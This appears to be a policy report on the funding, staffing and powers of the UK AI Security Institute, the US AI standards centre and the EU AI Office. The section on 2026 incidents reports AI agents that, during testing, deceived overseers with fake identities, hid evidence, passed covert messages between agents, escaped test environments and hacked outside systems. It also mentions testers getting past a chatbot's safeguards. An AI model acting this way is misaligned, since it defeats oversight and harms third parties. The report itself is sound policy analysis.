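Labour won the July 2024 general election and soon cancelled the planned Edinburgh supercomputer, but it kept the institute. By then the institute had staff, working relationships with the AI companies and an international reputation from the Bletchley summit. Closing it would have saved only tens of millions of pounds a year and left the government without its main source of technical advice on frontier models.

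The institute was also useful for Labour's plans. The party's manifesto had promised binding regulation for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, and any such law would need expert testers. The institute received its funding before the government acted on that promise. More than a year after the election, the government had not introduced a bill, according to the LabourList opinion article *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025).

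Labour did change the institute's purpose. On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute at a security conference in Munich. It would concentrate on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would no longer look at bias or freedom of speech. Under DSIT's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would also run a criminal misuse team with the Home Office and work more closely with defence scientists.

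Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change", which was largely true of its research on the most extreme risks. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he kept research into how AI could undermine human control as part of the institute's work. In 2026 the institute's website still listed alignment, control and AI's influence on people among its research areas. It had also published a study in 2025 finding that chatbots can change people's political opinions.

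However, the narrower remit dropped part of the institute's original task. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* criticises this, and the criticism is hard to answer, because a model that treats disabled job applicants unfairly can do a great deal of harm without any attacker or loss of control. Ministers could reasonably have decided that an institute of this size should specialise, but someone else then has to test frontier models for the harms it no longer covers.

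The security label probably helped protect the institute's budget. Kyle belonged to a government that wanted AI to produce economic growth, and in the same speech he rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists". Presenting the institute as a defence against criminals and hostile states gave growth-minded ministers a reason to support it, and gave the Home Office and the defence establishment an interest in its survival. The institute had a four-year budget settlement within four months of the renaming.

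But that settlement included the 9% cut, at a time when research spending in general was rising. The new name could have protected the institute only from a deeper cut, and there is no public evidence that the Treasury was planning one. The large increase came 20 months after the renaming, under a different prime minister and chancellor.

### New money after the 2026 incidents

Between the cut and the increase, AI models began to break into real computer systems. In August 2026, Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* described tests in which Anthropic's Mythos model, without being told to, tried to install malicious software, invented fake identities to win approval for its actions, and rewrote files to hide the evidence. The researchers stopped the exercise after about an hour, and the institute said it had never seen autonomy and deception emerge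 so clearly without prompting.

OpenAI disclosed that a group of its agents had left one another secret messages in an internal database during cybersecurity testing, and had found another channel when researchers removed the first. It said one of the agents had later tried to hack another company. Anthropic admitted that its agents had escaped from test environments and breached outside organisations. In September it emerged that an OpenAI model had hacked an Australian government health statistics website. On 22 October, governments and companies around the world took websites offline after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. The UK temporarily lost 32 government services, according to LBC's *Tech tycoons must not be allowed to ‘let rip’ with AI*.

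The Treasury announced the £120 million two days later. The PHP emergency is very unlikely to have determined the sum, because officials settle most of a Budget well before the final week. The Treasury's stated reasons were testing new systems and developing technical standards, and it did not mention any particular incident. The trade body techUK had also asked for more money for the institute in its own Budget submission, according to its *Budget Bytes* (2026).

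Even so, the earlier incidents are probably the main reason for the increase. The government cut the institute's budget in June 2025 and offered to raise it by half in October 2026. The institute had the same name and security remit on both dates, but the risks it studied had become news in between. An AFP report in The Straits Times, *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, presented the money as a response to growing concern about those risks. The change of prime minister may also explain part of the increase. Andy Burnham, who took office in July 2026, had given his AI minister a seat at the Cabinet table by September, though he might not have done so without the same bad news.

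A programme funded in response to alarms gets more money when countries and companies are competing for the same experts, and may get less in quiet periods, when it could recruit more easily. The four-year settlement gives the institute some protection against this, provided the department does not change it.

### What the tests found and who used them

DSIT reported that the institute had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models by March 2026. The institute had also published a report on trends in frontier AI and released Inspect, a free software tool that other researchers now use to run evaluations.

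The institute's work on Claude Mythos Preview is the best example of its speed. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 but did not release it to the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The institute was the only government body outside the US to get access for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after the announcement.

Many of the tests measure how well a model can attack a computer network. In one, a model must complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company, which would take a skilled human about 20 hours. The institute reported in spring 2026 that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete the attack far more quickly.

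The institute studies open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, as well as the newest commercial ones. It found that recent open-weight models were four to seven months behind the leading closed models on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Governments can use this gap to estimate roughly how long they have to prepare before a new hacking ability becomes available to everyone.

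The AI companies are the most direct users of the results. In spring 2026, the institute's testers took about six hours to break through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot and get it to give hacking tips. The testers pass their findings to the developer, which tries to fix the flaw and reports back. Davies told the New York Times that companies strengthen their systems in this way, but he was describing his own team's work. The institute also keeps much of its research private for security reasons, so outsiders cannot easily judge how many flaws the companies have fixed or how well.

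Ministers also use the institute's work. In late November 2026 its two directors warned the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that AI companies were increasingly using AI to build their next models, and that there was no reliable evidence that current safety methods would work on much more capable systems (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). Burnham read their main conclusion to a committee of MPs on 30 November (Reuters, in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

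At the same hearing he announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. The institute is to publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Few programmes of this size have such a short path from research to a head of government. It is too early to tell whether this will lead to better policy, because the committee is new and the standards do not exist yet.

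DSIT has no good public measure of any of this. DSIT's annual report places the institute's work under an outcome called "technology you can trust", and the only indicator for that outcome is the share of adults who say they have recently come across harmful content online. The institute could do its job perfectly without changing that figure. The count of 30 models measures activity, and it would be the same if nobody had acted on the results.

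### Testing by permission

The most serious objection to the institute is that it can test only what companies choose to show it and cannot stop a release if the results are alarming. The New York Times reported that the institute's researchers do not receive information about how the leading models are trained, although the institute claims on its website to have "privileged access" to companies' approaches to development.

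This problem looked theoretical for almost three years, until Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September 2026 without first giving the institute access. According to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time the company had left the institute out of its pre-release tests, and similar organisations in the US were given access. Anthropic did not explain the decision. British officials worried that American companies were becoming more protectionist.

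The government replied that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. But on 25 September, Kelly (2026) relayed reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the institute would not get access to new models from either company. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

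DSIT does not seem to have planned for losing access to AI models. At the end of March 2026, its annual report listed ten principal risks to the department's work, including the sudden failure of a research university and outages of public websites, but not this one. The closest was a general entry on geopolitical conditions, which concerned economic growth.

One argument for the voluntary arrangement is that it has given the institute access that a regulator might struggle to get. Companies have shared models before release and let the institute test them without their usual safeguards, which is how it learns what the models can do. Companies may be more open with a body that cannot fine them.

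Companies have the strongest reason to refuse the institute permission to test a model when they are in a hurry or expect an embarrassing result, which is also when testing matters most. If the institute publishes findings only on the models it receives, the public record may make the industry look safer than it is.

Legal powers would help with part of this. A British law could require companies to test a model before selling it in the UK, and those that want British customers would have a reason to comply. The law would do less about models that companies use only internally or share only with partners abroad, and it could not make an American company defy its own government. IT Pro reported that the US temporarily barred foreign users from two of Anthropic's models in June 2026. For now, ministers are relying on persuasion. In late November 2026, Burnham raised the risks with the heads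 of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, asked AI companies to be open about them, and offered the institute's help with independent evaluations.

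## The US AI safety centre: flat funding and changing leadership

The US founded its AI safety centre at the same time as the UK institute, but has given it much less money and less stable leadership. President Joe Biden's administration announced it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. President Donald Trump's administration has kept the centre and renamed it twice. Its staff have continued to test frontier models, but in June 2026 the administration stopped them from publishing the results.

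### From safety to super intelligence

NIST writes standards that companies can choose to follow, and the centre has also relied largely on voluntary cooperation. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) says that under Biden, the leading AI companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with the centre.

In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the centre the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. In a press release, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he argued that national security had served as a cover for censorship and regulation, and that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". The centre would concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. Lutnick also wanted it to compare American and foreign models, look for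 hidden weaknesses in the foreign ones, act as the AI industry's main contact in government, and resist foreign regulation that he considered burdensome.

The UK had made a similar move towards security four months earlier, but the US centre also acquired a commercial purpose. In March 2026, NIST (2026) listed the centre's focus areas, which included spreading AI through the US economy and helping American AI win acceptance abroad. There is some tension between promoting American models and publishing their faults. Even so, the testing seems to have changed little. Two people familiar with the centre said in July 2026 that it was still testing frontier models as it had under Biden, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The centre's head of AI safety was Paul Christiano, who had earlier led alignment work at OpenAI.

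In autumn 2026 the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for all artificial intelligence, so the new name did not limit the centre to studying machines cleverer than people. NIST's general web page on AI, which dates from 2017, is now also titled *Super intelligence*.

### Two directors in four months

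The centre lost two directors between April and July 2026. The first, former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, lasted four days. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, cited a Washington Post report that officials had asked him to resign after the White House realised he had worked at Anthropic. Transformer attributed the decision partly to the administration's hostility towards the company.

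Someone who tests a company's models should not have a stake in its success, so a former employee needs some vetting. But when the UK faced a similar problem, Ian Hogarth sold his Anthropic shares and stayed on as chair of its institute. Many of the people who understand frontier models best have worked at one of the few companies that make them, so ruling out candidates because of a past job there leaves the centre with far fewer people to choose from.

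Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, who had served in the Energy Department during Trump's first term, resigned in July after three months. The Commerce Department gave no reason and did not say when it would appoint a permanent successor, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*. Arvind Raman, a mechanical engineer whom the Senate had confirmed as head of NIST in May, took over as acting director and still held the role in November. Because he also runs NIST, which has about 2,700 posts, he can give the centre only part of his time.

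The centre stopped publishing before its director left, so the vacancy does not explain the change. In May 2026, while Fall was director, the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about agreements to test models from xAI, Google and Microsoft. The ban on publishing model reports followed in June, a month before he resigned. The UK institute, by contrast, kept publishing while it changed directors.

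Members of Congress began asking about the missing reports in August. In November the White House did not respond to the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre. There can be good reasons for secrecy. A detailed account of how a model breaks into networks could help criminals, and the UK institute keeps much of its own research private. But the centre could leave such details out of its reports, so these reasons hardly justify withholding every one.

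### What $10 million a year buys

Congress gave the centre $10 million in each of the fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. In the explanatory statement for 2026, quoted by Federal Budget IQ, lawmakers told NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research but "up to" $10 million on the centre, so NIST could have given the centre less.

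The centre also had a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for IT projects across the federal government. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, counts the loan as spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026, which brings its estimate of the centre's 2026 budget to about $15 million. A loan is a poor basis for permanent jobs, because it runs out and the agency may have to pay it back. In February 2024 the fund's managers began requiring agencies to repay at least half of new investments, and in May 2025 they moved towards full repayment, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal*.

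The loan also means that flat funding from Congress would now leave the centre with less to spend. If Congress gives it another $10 million for 2027 and none of the loan is left, the centre will have a third less than in 2026.

Comparisons with the UK institute also differ. The Associated Press put the US centre's budget at about one-eighth of the UK institute's, while Transformer put it nearer to one-sixth, probably because it counted the loan.

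IFP has published the most detailed estimate of what the centre needs. It worked out how many people the centre would need for each task that Lutnick and the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had given it. For each technical employee, it assumed a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington, and multiplied this by 1.8 to cover benefits and NIST's running costs, which comes to about $350,000. It then added one support employee for every six to ten technical staff, and 10% for overheads. Finally, it added 10% of that total for contracts and grants and 8% for computing.

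IFP assumed for simplicity that every post costs $350,000. On that assumption, the full cost of each is $350,000 × 1.10 × 1.18, or about $454,000. The table uses this figure to turn budgets into approximate staff numbers.

| Annual budget | What it represents | Staff it would support |
|---|---|---|
| $10m | Congress's funding, fiscal 2024 to 2026 | 22 |
| $15m | 2026 funding including the loan | 33 |
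| $26m | IFP's limited centre | 57 |
| $84m | IFP's centre with all its tasks | 185 |

$10 million supports about 22 people, of whom perhaps 19 would be technical. Even if the centre spent nothing on computing, contracts or extra overheads, it could afford only 28 people. They would have to cover hacking, biological and chemical weapons, foreign models, technical standards and work with other countries. The UK institute had more than 100 technical staff by March 2026.

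NIST's figures support IFP's cost per post. The administration's 2027 budget request would add 34 posts at the centre for $16 million, or about $472,000 each, according to NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*. But NIST would divide the money differently. It planned to pay most of the new scientists $143,913 or $169,279, well below IFP's assumed salary, and to spend about two-thirds of the increase on things such as equipment, research contracts and utilities. The planned salaries would not make recruitment easier. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told a House hearing in July that the people the centre needs could easily earn more in the private sector.

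IFP's limited centre would cost $26 million and run basic tests of new American and foreign models for the most serious risks. It could do little work with industry or other countries. For $84 million, the centre could test more models more often, work with the intelligence agencies on foreign AI projects, and help set up a system for sharing reports of AI attacks. Developing tests and standards would be the largest item, at $24.6 million before support staff and other costs.

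IFP openly argues for more funding, which is a reason for caution about its $84 million figure. It had joined more than 20 other organisations in ARI (2026), an April letter asking appropriators to raise the centre's budget, and it based its staffing figures partly on conversations with people who run evaluations professionally. As IFP acknowledges, the Action Plan's recommendations do not bind agencies, so a smaller centre could drop some of the recommended tasks.

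The estimate is probably too low, because IFP expects a set of tests to run for many years before it needs major changes. Frontier models are improving too fast for that. They can already complete the UK institute's 32-step simulated attack, and a test that every new model passes no longer helps to compare them. IFP's other figure, $850 million a year, is a poor guide. It is what the US would spend if it devoted the same share of government spending to the centre as the UK does to its institute, but testing a model doesn't cost more in a country with a bigger government.

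Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who has led the effort to put the centre into law, told Kratsios at the July hearing that it would eventually need "closer to $100 million a year". His figure is similar to IFP's, but the two estimates are for slightly different organisations. Obernolte has also drafted a broader bill with the Democrat Lori Trahan, which would authorise $100 million and also have the centre license and oversee private auditors of AI models. He admitted in June that nobody could yet say exactly how much the centre needed. Even if both estimates are twice as high as they should be, the centre has only about a fifth to a quarter of the money it needs.

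Money may not be the only limit on hiring, though. In fiscal 2025 NIST had $51 million for all its AI work, including the centre, but committed only $38 million. It had 81 AI posts but the equivalent of 67 full-time staff. NIST kept the remaining $13 million and planned to use it in 2026. But a body that cannot spend its existing budget on time would struggle to spend one eight times larger.

### The 2027 request and the stopgap budget

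The White House has asked for a much bigger budget for the centre, either $27 million or $28 million depending on the source. NIST's budget submission adds $16.053 million to a base of $11 million, which is slightly more than Congress's figure for 2026, for a total of $27 million. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a set of slides by two NIST officials, shows a rise from $11 million to $28 million.

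The slides appear to attribute the whole $17 million increase for NIST's AI work to the centre. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a hearing briefing, shows that $0.947 million of the increase was an adjustment to the existing AI budget, which NIST's tables list as inflation. The remaining $16.053 million was for expanding the centre, so $27 million is the better figure. That would more than double the centre's funding from Congress and roughly match IFP's limited version.

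The request is good evidence that the administration did not want to deprive the centre of funding. AI was the only NIST research area for which it sought an increase. It proposed cutting NIST's core laboratory funding from $844 million to $729 million, including cuts to quantum research, biotechnology and cybersecurity. It made the request in April 2026, the same month it removed Burns.

NIST also set targets for the centre's test reports on frontier models. With the extra money, the centre would publish eight in 2027 and 12 a year by 2029, rather than four and five. Two months later, the administration stopped the centre from publishing any. As long as that ban lasts, the centre will miss even the lower targets, however much money Congress gives it.

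Fiscal 2027 began on 1 October 2026, and Congress has not yet passed a full budget for it. The House bill would give NIST $725 million for research, excluding lawmakers' local projects, according to a summary by the House Appropriations Committee Democrats. That is $119 million less than the previous year, so any increase for the centre under this bill would mean deeper cuts elsewhere in NIST. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its version on 12 November. By 24 November the House had passed three of the year's twelve spending bills and the Senate none, according to the law firm Akin in *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026).

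A continuing resolution is holding most agencies at 2026 funding levels until 11 December. Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) reports that the White House budget office has sent Congress a list of exceptions it would want if the resolution were extended to 31 March. Democrats will take control of both chambers in January and may want to rewrite the spending bills.

If the stopgap lasts until March and Congress then approves the full $27 million, the centre will have about $5 million for the first half of the year and $22 million for the second. NIST can carry some research money into the following year, as it did with $81 million at the end of 2025, so it would not necessarily lose unspent money. But managers can't safely offer permanent jobs in December with money that Congress might not approve in the spring.

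The delay is frustrating because hardly anyone in Washington opposes a larger budget for the centre. Kratsios said it could "certainly benefit from more resources", the science committee's leaders from both parties agreed, and OpenAI asked policymakers to give the centre more money. No party would hold up a budget over the centre's small share, but the centre has to wait while Congress argues about much larger sums.

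### Money without a new budget

The administration could give the centre some extra support in the meantime. IFP estimates that NIST's leaders can reallocate about 70% of the agency's main research account, and the Commerce Department has a fund for one-off expenses that typically provides tens of millions of dollars a year. However, Congress's instructions for 2026 specify "up to $10 million" for the centre, which makes it harder for NIST to justify giving it much more. Other agencies could also lend the centre staff or pay it to run evaluations, but IFP doubts that such arrangements could support even the limited version.

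IFP also wants Congress to pass the EPIC Act, which would create a NIST Foundation, a non-profit that could collect money from companies and charities to support NIST's work. The foundation could pay for fellowships and joint projects on terms that federal rules make difficult, while Congress would continue to fund the centre's main work.

A foundation would suit some of these jobs better than others. A charity that pays for a year's fellowship in Washington gains no influence over any particular test. But if OpenAI or Google gave the money, the centre would be judging the models of its own funders and might hesitate to upset them. Strict rules on who can give, and for what, would reduce this problem. The proposal is not a quick remedy, because Congress has not passed the EPIC Act, which members introduced in the previous Congress and again in this one.

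### What a law would protect

No law specifically requires the centre to exist. NIST runs it and Congress funds it as part of NIST's AI work, so a future administration could easily close it or hand its work to someone else. Obernolte's bill, H.R. 9363, would change that. He introduced it on 18 June 2026, and the House science committee advanced it unanimously a week later, according to AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026).

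The House Science Committee's version, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), would require the commerce secretary to maintain the centre at NIST under a fourth name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The centre's duties would include making voluntary agreements with companies to test their models. The bill would also let the secretary hire up to 15 technical experts at salaries as high as the vice president's. The centre would have to report every year to two committees of Congress on its budget, goals and any staffing gaps. Legal status might also help the centre recruit, since scientists thinking of leaving well-paid jobs would have less reason to fear that it would disappear.

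H.R. 9363 would authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money. The bill could therefore give the centre a law of its own without increasing its funding. The centre has already received money without such a law.

The $20 million was a compromise. House committees may not approve bills that authorise more than a ceiling set by the chamber's appropriators, which was $20 million for this bill, Transformer reported. Obernolte called that amount "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but then withdrew it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported a higher figure but did not want to endanger the bill's progress. On IFP's assumptions, $20 million would pay for about 44 people. It is also $7 million less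 than the White House has requested for 2027, so a sceptical appropriator could cite the new law to argue for a smaller increase.

H.R. 9363 would not have prevented most of what went wrong in 2026. The commerce secretary would still choose the director, who would have no fixed term and no protection against dismissal, so an administration could again remove a director after four days, as happened to Burns. The bill would allow the director to publish evaluations but not require it. The bill's protections would end five years after it became law unless Congress renewed them.

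The bill also expressly rules out any regulatory or enforcement authority for the centre. The centre would need a company's consent to publish information the company had given it, and no federal, state or local government could use that information to regulate the company. These protections should make companies more willing to cooperate, but they also mean that officials who learned of a serious flaw from a company's documents could not base a rule for that company on it.

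The committee's version allows, but does not require, a study of whether the centre should leave NIST. Some lawmakers have discussed moving it to another department because the Commerce Department's main purpose is economic growth, which can conflict with safety. One candidate is the Energy Department, which has national security expertise and runs the Genesis Mission, a research programme with AI companies. A move would put the centre through months of reorganisation, and the centre would still depend on the goodwill of whichever secretary was in charge.

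The committee vote is the last step in AIP's record of the bill, which will lapse if it has not passed both chambers by the time the new Congress begins on 3 January. The same committee passed an earlier bill in September 2024, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all endorsed it (House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024)), but it never became law.

### Results that nobody has to use

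In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted exports of two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. The centre was supposed to inform decisions like this. Its staff appear to have tested one of the models days before Anthropic had to withdraw it, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what it could do. Yet according to Transformer, the outcome depended mostly on a struggle between people close to the president, including the treasury secretary, the White House chief of staff and the investor David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. The centre also played only a minor part in the decisions to delay and then approve OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

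The problem was the centre's lack of authority, because neither the officials making the decision nor the companies had to take its findings into account. A shortage of money or leadership was not the cause, since the centre had managed to run its tests and had a director at the time.

Each of the three weaknesses needs a different remedy. More money would let the centre test more models and test them more thoroughly. A permanent director could press companies for access and argue for the budget, and might persuade good candidates that the centre has a future. But if the White House can ignore a test report and forbid its publication, a well-funded centre with an excellent director could still have little effect.

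Transformer noted that OpenAI and Anthropic, in their safety reports on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable, credited the UK institute with finding several vulnerabilities and the US centre with none. The centre may have had too few staff to find any, or it may have found some that the companies did not mention. Outsiders cannot check whether it did while its reports stay private.

Like the US centre, the UK institute has no power to compel companies or ministers. Its influence comes from published results and close links to the prime minister's office. The US centre no longer draws influence from published results, but it may now be gaining similar political links.

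### Closer to the White House

In autumn 2026 the administration asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office, according to two former government officials who spoke to the Associated Press anonymously to protect current staff. Critics fear that political appointees could change or suppress test results to please the technology industry. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, sees a wider pattern in which the administration treats model safety as an issue of national security and secrecy, at the expense of privacy, civil rights and consumer protection.

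Others argue that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The June decisions support the point about prominence, since the people who made them had access to Trump. If the centre's scientists had taken part, their test results might have counted for more. The case for extra money is weaker, because the White House had already asked for $27 million in April, months before the new arrangement, and only Congress can appropriate it. The budget office could still help by requesting an exception for the centre in the next stopgap funding bill.

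The White House has meanwhile given some of the same work to other people. On 29 September 2026, Trump and leading AI companies agreed on a voluntary safety pact, the White House accord. According to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, the companies promised to try to stop their products from hacking into other systems and to work with independent auditors, who would assess whether AI systems behave as their designers intended. Trump called for "tremendous self-policing". By November his administration had not said how it would check that the companies kept their promises.

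This leaves the centre's role unclear. Logan Koepke, of the civil rights group Upturn, asked what government testing is for if companies have their own evaluators and hire outside ones. One answer is that the government needs a way to check the outside evaluators, because a company can dismiss them or refuse them access. Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office, seemed to accept this in October when he said that officials would not "sit around and wait" for companies to report on themselves (MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*). Checking the outside evaluators' work would require people who can test a frontier model, and the centre already employs some of the best in government.

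Kupor is one of the four leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump created in early October to coordinate federal AI policy. The others are the director of national intelligence, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer. The force answers to the president and his chief of staff, but it has no authority in law, as Stan (2026) points out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. Trump or a successor could dissolve it as quickly as Trump set it up.

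H.R. 9363 would give the centre more secure access to the same people. The director would take part in every multi-agency White House process on AI policy and could send recommendations directly to the National Security Council. Under the informal arrangement, the White House decides when to consult the centre and can stop at any time.

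## The EU AI Office: legal powers with few staff

The EU's AI Office can order a company to hand over information about a frontier model, which neither the UK institute nor the US centre can do. The office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive body, which set it up in 2024 to carry out the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The Act fixes the office's duties and the dates when they begin, so they are hard to abolish when the political mood changes. But it doesn't set staff numbers, and in July 2026, days before its strongest powers began, the office had 145 staff, fewer than 40 of them in the unit for the most capable models.

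### Powers that began in August 2026

National authorities enforce the AI Act for most AI systems, meaning products and services that use AI. The Commission alone enforces the rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks (Marcelin, 2026, *Enforcement of the AI Act*). Companies with the most capable of these models have extra duties, such as evaluating them for large-scale risks.

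The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Since 2 August 2026 it has had three main powers, which Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes:

1. Under Article 91, it can require a company to provide technical documents and other information about a model.
2. Under Article 92, if that information is not enough or its scientific advisers raise an alert, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for access to the model, including its source code.
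3. Under Article 93, it can require the company to obey the rules or reduce a risk. In the most serious cases it can restrict the model or take it off the EU market.

The Commission can also settle a case without a fine by making a company's promises legally binding, much as it does in competition cases. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% would be more than €9 billion.

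These powers address the weakness that Anthropic exposed in the UK when it launched Mythos 5.1 without letting the institute test it. The Act covers any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it is based, but gives the Commission less power over a company that keeps its best model for internal use or does not offer it in Europe.

The office's first choice is to hold "technical compliance dialogues" with companies rather than issue orders, according to the European Commission's help page, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. In these talks, which the office has held since 2025, staff review a company's safety practices and suggest improvements. The new powers are for cases where talking is not enough, but companies probably take the talks more seriously now that a fine could follow.

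### Fewer than four people per company

Counts of the safety unit's staff range from 36 to over 40. The responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said it had over 40 in an answer to the European Parliament reported in June (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). In late July, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gave 36. Two days later, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) quoted a Commission official's figure of 38. The official also said that 34 people worked in the regulation and compliance unit. The office's four remaining teams had 73.

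Virkkunen has counted about ten companies with the most advanced models. If the safety unit divided its 38 people equally among them, each company would be assigned fewer than four. Each group would have to understand biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control, and keep up with every new model its company released. The UK institute, which has no law to enforce, has more than 100 technical staff.

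The office has grown. In December 2024 the German MEP Axel Voss counted about 85 staff, of whom about 30 were working on the Act, and called for more than 200 to implement it (Voss (2024), in *Getting serious about AI rules*). By July 2026 the safety and compliance units had 72 people, more than twice the 30 Voss counted working on the Act but about a third of the number he called for.

Shortly before the new powers took effect, researchers and campaigners sent the Commission an open letter urging it to use those powers in full. The signatories included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and several members of the European Parliament, according to CERNAI, an AI research centre at the University of Pavia. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, told Soares that only about 35 people worked on enforcement and that they should concentrate on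 the few companies with the most capable models.

The best-known staffing target is at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Christoph traces it to an earlier report by the think tank Pour Demain, which judged the office's planned staff and budget inadequate for its enforcement work. He does not explain how Pour Demain reached 160, so it is better read as a campaigner's target than as a measured need.

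Growing from 38 people in July 2026 to 160 at the end of 2030 is at least achievable. It would take a net gain of a little over two people a month, and the whole office grew by about three a month between December 2024 and July 2026. The Commission's budget papers put the staff cost of a contract post at about €101,000 a year, so 122 more people would cost roughly €12 million a year. That is little by EU standards, but the office might not find enough people with the right skills at those salaries.

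### The 38 new posts

At the end of July 2026, several news outlets reported that the office was getting 38 more people. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, described them as a new team that would begin monitoring AI companies. The safety unit also had 38 people, but the matching number does not establish that these were the same people.

The European Commission first proposed 38 new posts for the AI Office in November 2025, in the financial statement attached to its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), a proposal to amend the AI Act. The proposal gave the office new work, mainly supervising AI systems whose maker also built the underlying model, and AI inside very large online platforms and search engines. The Commission estimated that this work would take 53 full-time staff. It planned to move 15 from other work in the office and hire the other 38.

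The 38 are additional to the office's existing staff, but the Commission requested them to cover new duties, not for the safety unit. Even if all of them arrive, the office will have 15 fewer people for its old duties. Some of the 38 may still end up in the safety unit. The Commission's recruitment notice, *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), offers about 40 contract jobs, probably including these 38, and says that most will be in the safety and compliance units, depending on the candidates and the office's needs.

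McNeil's report was also premature. The notice covers jobs during 2027, subject to that year's EU budget and the next long-term budget, which starts in 2028. It also allows the Commission to postpone or stop recruitment. The 2025 financial statement had included six months of pay for extra contract staff in 2026, but the new duties started on 2 August 2026, before the extra staff arrived.

### EU recruitment rules

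Hiring was the slowest step for the UK institute too, and the AI Office must hire under stricter rules. Applicants must be EU citizens, know two EU languages and pass a standard EU selection test. Answering the 2026 notice only puts a candidate's name in a database, which officials search when a post becomes vacant. They may then invite the best matches to take the test or attend an interview. Successful candidates get a one-year contract, which the Commission can extend to six years at most.

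An experienced engineer would have to leave a secure job, and possibly their country, for that one-year contract, and the pay is modest by industry standards. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that in autumn 2025 the office was advertising salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, with low taxes. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, told Transformer that the Commission's rigid pay scales leave little room to compete with private companies. The UK institute, by contrast, can pay more than ordinary civil service rates.

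Hiring takes months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. The Commission also tries to keep a balance among 27 nationalities, which Baneth thought was an unwritten political preference, not a formal rule. The citizenship requirement probably matters more. The UK institute says it can employ people of nearly any nationality in many technical roles, while the AI Office cannot hire Americans or, since Brexit, Britons unless they also hold an EU passport. Many of the Europeans who qualify prefer to work in the US, London or Paris. At least two of the office's staff moved to the UK institute in 2025.

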